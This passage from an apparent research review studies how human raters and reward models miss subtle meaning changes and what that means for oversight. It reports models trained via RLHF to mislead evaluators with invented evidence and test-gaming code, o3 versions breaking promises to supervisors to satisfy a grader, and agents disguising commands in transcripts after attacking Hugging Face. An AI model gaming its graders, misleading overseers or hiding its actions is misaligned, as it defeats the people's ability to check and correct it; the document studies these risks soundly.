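Over-reliance on existing marks can cause false alarms, when a rater keeps a wrong mark, and misses, when a rater assumes that unmarked text is sound. The tendency to stay close to a suggestion is called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found it in crowd workers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material with suggestions from a language model, but left open whether specialists would resist it better. Riley's results with false marks suggest that most, but not all, professional translators resist it.

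One remedy is to show the model's suggestions only after the rater has made a first judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order when people labelled what short texts reveal about their speakers. The model still helped by picking up some cases that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian". The rater has to do a full unaided reading first, but the two readings stay independent, as Pólya's estimate of missed errors requires.

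### Marks made in advance by a machine

If a machine marks errors first, the rater needs to read the text only once. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tried this with ESA in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, using the same English–German translations as Kocmi and colleagues' test of ordinary ESA. GPT-4 marked suspected errors and their severity, then professional translators corrected the marks and chose the overall score themselves. GPT-4 tended to mark too much, which the researchers preferred to marking too little because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching for a missed error.

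| | ESA | ESA with machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between one rater's scores two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Planted nonsense marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored worse | 86% | 76% |

GPT-4 alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment, so most of the additional marks came from the machine. They may still be correct, since WMT's own raters had marked about twice as many errors in the same translations, and the assisted raters' scores matched the WMT scores somewhat more closely than ordinary ESA scores did.

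The higher agreement is weaker evidence of quality than the gain in Riley's experiment. Assisted raters saw the same machine marks before scoring a segment, so their scores would probably have been closer even if the marks had been wrong.

Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether raters still looked for errors that the machine had not marked. They planted nonsense, as the earlier ESA study had, in 12 of every 100 segments and left it unmarked. Raters marked it 71% of the time, more often than the ESA raters, who had no machine marks. They also became more critical after these checks, accepting 73% of the machine's marks in the document just after one, compared with 84% in the document just before it.

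This is good evidence that most raters kept reading the text, but different people worked under the two schemes, and the scores in the last row of the table suggest otherwise. The test also covered only nonsense, not subtle changes of meaning.

Riley's translators also kept searching when they started from a machine's marks. A human first reading produced 2.7 times as many marks as the language models did, but once people had revised the machine's marks, the lists were about as long as those from an unaided human reading (91% as long in Chinese to English and 103% in English to German). Compared with the unaided reading, this took 12% and 2% less time respectively, and the resulting marks generally agreed better with those that people had made and then revised.

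GPT-4 found no errors in about 24% of the segments in Zouhar's study, and in 88% of these the raters added none. The researchers suggest saving money by skipping segments in which GPT-4 finds no errors. Doing so would have changed the order of only one pair of systems, so it makes sense for ranking, but it would be risky for someone looking for subtle changes of meaning. Raters may have added nothing because they trusted GPT-4 or because the segments were sound, and nobody can find the errors GPT-4 missed without reading the segments. Any bias in GPT-4's marking can also carry over to the assisted raters' scores. GPT-4's own translations came first in both.

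In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct machine translations with highlights from software, with highlights based on other translators' corrections, or with none. No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster, and the human-based highlights had only modest advantages over the automatic ones.

### A checklist for changed claims

Instructions can direct a rater's attention without pointing to any particular word. Kaliutau's audit of November 2026, in which language models judged altered passages, also tested a short checklist. For each source, the judges had to decide which of three versions kept its meaning: the altered passage, the source with only a heading added, and a passage that contradicted the source.

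The checklist required them to check every factual claim, qualification and negation, as well as possibility, frequency, scope and causes. They also had to reject any version that changed the degree of certainty, even if the gist was the same. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage.

| Judge | Only one sentence altered | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
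|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

When Kaliutau compared verdicts on the same passages, the checklist cut false approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. For every judge, this reduction was at least as large as the increase caused by rewording.

The checklist directs judges' attention and also sets a stricter standard, so a lower rate of false approvals doesn't prove that the judges noticed more. In one passage, "we often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "we always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this change when the rest of the passage was intact. When the rest was also reworded, it approved the passage, noting the shift from "often" to "always" in its explanation but calling it minor. With the checklist, it rejected the same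 reworded passage. It had identified the altered word both times, so the difference was in the standard it applied. Such cases were probably a minority. Only 26 of the 166 explanations for false approvals of reworded passages contained both the old and the new word, although the explanations were short and may have been incomplete.

A stricter standard could also lead judges to reject sound rewrites. With the checklist, three of the judges still accepted every version that had only a new heading, while GLM accepted 90% of them, compared with 95% without the checklist. The experiment didn't test how often judges using the checklist would reject thoroughly reworded passages that kept the meaning, which are harder to judge than a new heading. Judges may also have rejected some passages because the rewording changed the meaning in other ways.

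One person chose the edits, and Kaliutau did not run the test with human judges. The closest human evidence comes from the *Last Translation Benchmark*, where rules naming the likely mistakes greatly widened the gap between human and machine translations. Each rule applied to a single sentence and nearly gave away the answer. A general checklist reveals much less, and people would have to apply it to every sentence of a long document without losing concentration. It would probably still help somewhat, since readers in the text-change experiments caught more changes when something drew their attention to the changed word.

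### Critiques for human raters

A critique describes a suspected problem, so the rater can judge the argument as well as the location. In an early experiment, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of long passages. People who also saw eight critiques by a language model, which they could adopt or edit, listed about 50% more flaws than those who saw none.

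People had written some of the summaries to be misleading, each with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's critiques.

The writers of these summaries also judged whether the raters' other complaints were valid. They accepted 73% of the complaints from unaided raters and 71% of those from assisted raters. With assistance, the number of valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Someone reading every complaint would therefore see about 70% more invalid ones. All the summaries in this check were deliberately flawed, so it doesn't show how often raters would raise false alarms about sound summaries.

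McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. The model caught many more of the bugs that had been planted in the code. Contractors who started from the model's comments wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors, but not more complete than the model's own. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model did, though more than unaided contractors. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so much of their contribution was to remove false complaints. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, other contractors preferred the aided reviews to the unaided ones more than 60% of the time.

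McAleese and colleagues also ran the model on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless. When the model flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer, and they lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the model had flagged, and contractors may have believed some false critiques. Even so, many of the first raters had evidently overlooked serious problems.

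Current models are much better at finding errors than those of 2022 and 2024, so the shares of errors found are out of date. How people respond to a mistaken critique may have changed less.

### How people respond when the machine is wrong

The information a tool shows the rater makes a large difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with or without help from a fact-checking model. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

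Some workers saw only the model's search results and quotations from web pages, not its verdicts. When the model's verdict was right, these workers judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5%. Workers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts judged 86% correctly when the model was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

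The overall effect depends on how often the machine is right. If it is right in a share p of cases, raises accuracy by g points in those cases and lowers it by l points in the others, it helps on average when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

In Jain's experiment, showing the full output raised accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right. With the model right 60.5% of the time, a loss of about 23 points when it was wrong would cancel this gain. If the model were right 90% of the time, the loss would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Showing a verdict may therefore improve average accuracy on easy items and still mislead people on hard ones, where a human check matters most.

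The benefit can also disappear with practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the low-confidence sentences, showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than working alone.

People who can't read a translation depend on such tools even more. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether translated COVID-19 guidance was safe to share. Some of the translations contained planted errors. Each person decided once without help and again with one of four aids. Highlighted errors did not significantly improve their decisions, although highlights had helped bilinguals in Briakou's experiments. A written assessment by a language model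 and a translation back into English both did. The most effective aid was a table of questions about the source, each answered once from the original and once from the back-translation. Highlights and written assessments led people to change their minds more often, including when their first decision had been right.

A question table could reveal an omission by giving the reader two different answers to compare. For the drilling report, the table might include the question "Which wells need no monthly test?" The answer from the source would be "those sealed before 2010", and the answer from a faulty translation would be "none". This works only if the software generates a question about the missing exception, and Ki's tables had fewer than three questions on average.

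The most direct measurement of hits and false alarms comes from a study of different material, educational videos. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored the videos and then saw a language model's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the model's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. The raters disagreed with 51% of the scores that were too high, 40% of those that were too low and 10% of those that were about right.

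| Size of the planted error | Wrong scores caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

Overall, the raters caught 44% of the wrong scores, with a d′ of 1.1 and a criterion, c, of 0.7. They could tell right scores from wrong ones to some extent, and did better when the error was larger, but they leaned clearly towards accepting what the machine had written. If the same applies to critiques of a text, raters will be most likely to accept a false complaint when it is only slightly wrong.

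Raters who accepted a wrong score from the machine did not usually copy it. They had already scored each video themselves, and they revised only 21% of their ratings where the machine was wrong. About one in six of these revisions moved towards the wrong score, which amounts to less than 4% of all ratings where the machine was wrong. The raters' reluctance to revise also limited the benefit of correct scores, since they changed only 17% of their ratings where the machine was right.

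Machines also miss errors, including some of the kinds that human readers miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false complaints. The reviewers were given only the altered papers, with nothing to show what was missing. A tool that also has the source can check the output for each of the source's conditions and exceptions.

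## What missed changes do to preference data and reward models

Preference data record which output a rater chose, but usually not why. If a rater picks the summary that says the wells "will leak", the developer can't tell whether the rater overlooked the change or saw it and thought it unimportant. The reward model learns the same thing either way. The damage depends on how often raters miss changes and what they base their choice on when they do.

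### A simple model of a rater's choice

The model in this part is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. A rater compares an accurate text with one that contains a meaning change. With probability d, the rater notices the change and prefers the accurate text. (This d is an ordinary probability, unlike the sensitivity measure d′.) Otherwise the rater goes by surface appeal, such as tone or length, and picks the accurate text with probability g. The chance of choosing the accurate text is then

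P = d + (1 − d)g

If neither text has more surface appeal, g is 0.5, and P is above one half as soon as raters notice anything at all. The trouble starts when the changed text is the more appealing one. For g below 0.5, P exceeds one half only if

d > (0.5 − g) / (1 − g)

Raters must notice at least 17% of the changes if g is 0.4, and at least 29% if g is 0.3. A g below 0.5 is plausible for some changes, such as "may leak" becoming "will leak", because more assertive wording can make a text seem more accurate. I see no obvious reason to expect a g below 0.5 when a summary swaps two names.

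If raters notice half of the changes and g is 0.4, P is 0.70. If they notice only a fifth and g is 0.3, P is 0.44. The table shows how often the majority prefers the accurate text in each case, assuming the raters judge independently.

| Number of raters | d = 0.5, g = 0.4 | d = 0.2, g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 39% |
| 25 | 98% | 27% |
| 101 | over 99% | 11% |

Extra raters correct random misses, but they make the result worse if most raters lean towards the wrong text.

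Averages can hide this problem. Suppose that raters notice 90% of the changes in half of the pairs and 10% in the other half, with g at 0.4 in both halves. A single rater still chooses correctly 70% of the time on average. A majority of five is right in nearly all of the easy pairs but only 43% of the hard ones, or 71% overall, so the four extra raters raise accuracy by only about one percentage point.

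Nobody has measured d and g for ordinary preference data. The closest figure for d may come from Saunders and colleagues, whose unaided raters found 27% of the flaws deliberately hidden in summaries. At that rate, most raters would favour the changed text if g were below about 0.32.

The model also assumes that every rater who notices an error prefers the other text, which overstates the effect of noticing. If raters notice half of the changes but let only 40% of those decide their choice, the effective value of d is 0.2. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, factual errors and inconsistencies lowered an output's overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. The weight raters give to errors also depends on their instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they produced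 training data for its InstructGPT models, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

### From choices to reward scores

Developers usually convert choices into scores with the formula given earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model. For each comparison, training minimizes

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Suppose that many raters compare the same two texts and a share P of them prefer the accurate one. If Δ is the accurate text's lead in score, the average loss is

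−P ln σ(Δ) − (1 − P) ln(1 − σ(Δ))

Its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − P, so the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = P. Solving for the lead gives

Δ = ln(P / (1 − P))

| Changes noticed (d) | g | P | Reward gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 17% | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.44 | −0.24 |

The reward for accuracy shrinks as raters miss more changes. In the last row it is negative, so the reward model scores the changed text higher than the accurate one. If the developer first reduces five raters' choices to a majority vote, the gap between the two scores widens whichever text it favors, from 0.85 to 1.64 and from −0.24 to −0.45.

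A real reward model generalizes from features of the texts instead of learning a separate gap for every pair, and this can reduce the problem. Even if raters notice only 20% of changes, they will choose the accurate text 60% of the time when the two texts are equally appealing. A reward model that could separate accuracy from appeal would learn a small reward for accuracy and give its highest scores to texts with both qualities. But no text can have both when the appeal comes from the error itself. A summary can be accurate and well organised, but one that accurately says "may leak" can't also have the confidence of "will leak".

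The next stage of training magnifies these gaps. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the standard result. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on raters' preferences.) Developers reward high scores but penalize the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. If λ is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of one output against another by

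e^(Δ/λ)

The main training runs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a penalty of 0.05. At that value, a gap of −0.24 multiplies the odds of "may leak" against "will leak" by about 1/124. A language model that initially wrote each equally often would end up writing "will leak" more than 99% of the time. Actual training may not reach this theoretical result, and the reward model's scores are approximate. But when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in the wrong direction can make the inaccurate wording the usual one.

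### Agreement in well-known preference datasets

Researchers rarely know which output in a pair is more accurate, so they report how often people make the same choice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four outputs, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The study's researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with the hired raters on 46% of the summaries and 38% of the texts judged for sentiment.

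Later projects mostly asked people to compare two outputs, a task on which random guessing would score 50%. The next table includes the summarization and InstructGPT projects, *Safe RLHF* (2023), and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

| Project | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired raters with each other | 72% |
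| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Raters who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Other raters, hired without a screening test | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowd workers with researchers | about 63% |
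| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers, one overall choice | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers, helpfulness only | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers, safety only | 66.5% |

Screening could have raised some of these figures. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. But the unscreened InstructGPT raters agreed with each other slightly more than the screened ones did.

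In the simple model, two independent raters agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², which is 58% in the first case and 51% in the second. The reported figures are higher, so many of the real comparisons probably involved clearer differences than one changed word. Shared taste could also explain the higher figures. If raters never noticed a change and 90% of them chose the wrong text for its surface appeal, two raters would agree 82% of the time, more than in any row of the table.

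The summarization project offers a partial test of whether raters' mistakes are random. When the researchers used the majority choice of three raters instead of a single rater's choice, agreement with their own choices rose from 72% to 77%. If every rater and researcher were an independent, noisy judge of the same right answer, 72% agreement would imply that each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher on 78% of the pairs. The observed 77% is close to that, which is good evidence that much of the disagreement behaves like random noise and that voting removes some of it. The test can't detect changes that the raters and the researchers both overlooked, because those count as agreement.

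The project also rarely used voting, since it usually collected one choice per comparison to cover more pairs. The researchers did reach about 95% agreement on pairs they had discussed. They may have pointed out details that their colleagues had missed, or simply persuaded them to agree.

Individual raters can be just as inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on strong ones. The sample is small, but 68% is no higher than the agreement between different people in several of the older projects. A person who chooses on a vague impression could easily choose differently the next time, whereas stable differences in taste would not make people reverse their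 own choices.

### Missed errors or differences in taste

Disagreement between raters is a poor guide to missed errors because raters also disagree when they want different things from an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in two large datasets, where raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers attributed each disagreement to one or more causes. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors played a part in only 14% and 24%.

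The error figures include mistakes that one rater saw and another missed, and mistakes that both saw but weighed differently. They leave out mistakes that everyone missed. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models produced about as large a reward gap between two outputs when raters were split as when they agreed, even when trained on every rater's choice. Developers therefore can't rely on small gaps to identify doubtful comparisons.

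Studies from 2026 raise further doubts about what preference data measure, but most of them concern taste, values or weak opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person gave a simple "Hello" and its friendly reply scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Among 44 large inconsistencies, the researchers classed 25 as cases where the person probably had no real opinion and 14 as opinions made up on the spot. Only four, which looked like problems with the task itself, come close to missed errors. In one of these, the model had repeated the prompt, and the same person scored this 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, probably because they had not read it carefully the first time.

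The same study found that inconsistency can bias the combined ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. The rater may have failed to recognise what the second request meant, which would also matter for detecting changes of meaning, but the ratings alone aren't enough to tell.

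Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress during the work could shift raters' choices. They have no data on preference raters and present this as a hypothesis to test, but their arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, including a tendency to miss the same changes. If affected raters make a share f of the choices, and the bias lowers their chance of picking the better text by δ, the overall chance falls by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the fall is 3 points, however many raters take part. If raters would otherwise split evenly between the two texts, this changes the reward gap by about 0.12.

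Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate how much precision is lost if raters who work under the same conditions tend to make similar choices. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data are only as precise as those from about 48 independent raters. They chose the correlation for illustration, because nobody has measured it for preference raters.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreement that involves no mistake. In the study, 20 Malaysians accepted or rejected each of three responses to prompts about local life. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people who judged them. A dataset that keeps only the winner would treat the other acceptable responses as worse. For example, people could reasonably accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or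 1963, when Malaysia was formed, as the year of Malaysia's independence. These results are a good reason not to treat every minority choice as an error, but they have little bearing on whether raters notice that "some" has become "all".

*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public website for comparing language models, warns that users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both responses carefully. In the simple model, a voter who hardly reads the responses has a d near zero.

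### Whether training makes errors harder to notice

Training that rewards raters' approval could favour wrong answers that raters fail to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people check a model's answers before and after such training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

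The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who usually wrote only a few simple tests.

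| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, people approved about 60% more wrong answers in both cases. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong answers that people approve. In signal detection theory, this is the miss rate if the task is to report errors, so the hit rate in the first row fell from 59% to 35%.

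Training barely improved the answers themselves. People tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' tests. In one example, the new program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the old one, yet only the new one passed every test the student tried.

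These errors differ from a changed word in a summary. People had to judge a whole answer or program under time pressure, and the models were small ones from 2023. If its setup was sound, the experiment is still the most direct evidence that optimizing for approval can lower the share of errors people catch.

### Criticism and a failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that study's setup. They found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, because the code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same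 letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the version with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

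In the simple model, a reward model without access to the story has a d of zero. It can only reward arguments that sound right, and the language model can't answer correctly often enough for accuracy to raise its reward. Wen's reading result is therefore better evidence about training with a reward that carries almost no information about correctness than about ordinary preference training.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism has limits. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would approve after the corrected training. They also did not retrain the programming model or the model with the task-specific reward, though they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems. According to them, Wen's team regards the reward models' limited information as part of the design, since human evaluators have limited information too. Chandna's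 team accepts that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and questions only how strongly it operates in normal training.

Wen's team also trained models on whether the answer was correct. This raised people's approval of wrong answers much less than training on the imperfect rewards did, which supports the view that the imperfect rewards caused the rise, rather than training itself.

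### Models that follow their grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) later studied whether training can teach a model to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of fictional documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

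| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the grader's supposed preferences mattered far more later in training. The models also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters of coding style. The grader in these experiments was automated, not human, and none of the tasks involved subtle changes of meaning.

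The connection to missed changes is therefore indirect. A language model can drift towards errors that raters miss without representing the raters, because training does not penalise those errors. A model that does track its grader might go further and be accurate only where it expects to be checked. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model would pursue what looks correct over what is correct if the grader is flawed. Their experiments make this behaviour more plausible, but nobody has shown it for the kinds of wording that human raters overlook.

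### Large errors and better labels

Preference training can improve accuracy even when raters miss many errors, because many comparisons involve errors that are easy to see. If raters notice 90% of an obvious kind of error, the reward model learns to score outputs without that error much higher. The InstructGPT models invented facts less often than GPT-3 in tasks such as summarization and gave somewhat more truthful answers on a separate test, so raters' choices evidently carried useful information about accuracy. But training removes the most obvious errors first, so later comparisons are more likely to depend on small differences or on style.

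Imperfect labels can still be useful. In the summarization project, removing raters' low-confidence choices hurt the reward model, and excluding raters with lower agreement rates did not help. One would expect both results if most of the mistakes were random. Keeping imperfect labels would not help with a change that nearly all raters overlook.

Developers can avoid the problem where software can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a result with a known solution, but the check has to be thorough. Wen's programming reward also came from automatic tests, and training on only the two easiest tests produced programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Few summaries come with an automatic test that would detect a dropped exception. Ghafouri and colleagues add that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation,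 even as developers rely more on checkable rewards.

Raters can also work with better information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers as a common fault of preference data, and recommends fact-checking, expert labels and access to sources. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters with science or engineering degrees saw the reference answer next to the two responses. They had to judge correctness first and could consider length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. They could also call the responses equally good or both bad, so a rater who noticed no difference didn't have to choose the more polished one.

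Some doubt remains even with expert labels. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained staff and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 comparisons and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group preferred one output and the other rated the two equal.

The summarization project used an aid that took less work. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed had they read the post first. A rater who has written "the wells are certain to leak" has a better chance of noticing that, according to the source, they only may leak. With g at 0.3, raising the share of changes that raters notice from 20% to 50% would move the reward gap from −0.24 to 0.62, while asking more raters to compare the texts in the old way would leave the gap negative.

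## What this means for oversight by human comparison

People also compare texts to decide whether an AI system is safe to use or has followed its instructions. If a reviewer misses a change in these comparisons, it may go straight into use without anyone looking at it again.

### Four tasks that depend on noticing a difference

| Task | What the reviewer compares | What approval assumes |
|---|---|---|
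| Approving a rewrite as equivalent | The original and the new version | The reviewer would notice any change that matters |
| Replacing an old model | Both models' answers to the same prompts | Raters notice worse answers, and these are common enough to affect the totals |
| Checking a summary of an AI's work | The summary and the record of what the system did | The record is genuine, and the reviewer finds what the summary leaves out |
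| Judging a debate between two AI systems | Arguments for opposite answers | One side points out the other's error, and the judge believes it |

A company might ask a model to shorten the operating rules for an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer. The old rule requires the agent to ask before deleting any file, except temporary files that it created. The model shortens the exception to "except temporary files". A reviewer who approves the two versions as equivalent lets the agent delete other people's temporary files without asking.

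Checking a summary against the record can take more reading than people can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. If each transcript held a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". The record was also not fully genuine, because in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had made some commands look like different ones, though only on a small scale.

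Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. Two systems argue before a human judge, and each is meant to point out the other's errors so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The judge still has to recognise that an objection is sound when the other system denies it.

### Rare changes among many outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, 10 of which contain a harmful change of meaning. With a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer catches 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 500 of the other 9,990, so only about one flag in 84 is correct.

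Someone then has to review the flagged items. The table shows the results when each further reviewer has the same two rates, checks only what the previous reviewer flagged, and judges independently.

| | Real changes still flagged | False alarms still flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one reviewer | 6.0 | 500 | 1% |
| After two | 3.6 | 25 | 13% |
| After three | 2.2 | 1.2 | 63% |

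The false alarms nearly disappear, but most of the real changes also go undetected. In practice, a second reviewer might do better, because they would have far fewer outputs to read and a particular passage to examine.

The first reviewer could also flag fewer outputs. Their 60% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate correspond to a d′ of about 1.9, well above the 1.1 that experts reached when they checked a language model's scores for educational videos. With a d′ of 1.9, a reviewer who raised only 6 false alarms would catch about one of the ten changes. Catching 6 changes with that few false alarms would require a d′ of about 3.5.

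Comparing a new model with an old one side by side produces no list of flags to check, but it is even less suited to detecting rare changes. Suppose the two models are otherwise equally good and the new one makes a harmful change in 10 of 10,000 answers. Even if raters noticed all 10 and chose the old model's answer each time, the new model's win rate would fall only from 50% to 49.95%, because it would have lost about five of those comparisons anyway. The standard error for 10,000 comparisons is half a percentage point, ten times the fall.

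### What a clean review proves

When a reviewer reads many outputs and flags none, the result sets a limit on how common harmful changes can be. The limit depends on the hit rate. Let p be the share of outputs that contain a change and d the hit rate (not d′). The chance that the reviewer reads n outputs and reports no real change is

(1 − pd)^n ≈ e^(−npd)

This chance falls to 5% when npd is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the share of altered outputs is therefore

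p ≤ 3 / (nd)

Statisticians call the version with a perfect hit rate the rule of three.

| Hit rate | Upper bound after 1,000 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 5% | 6% | 60,000 |

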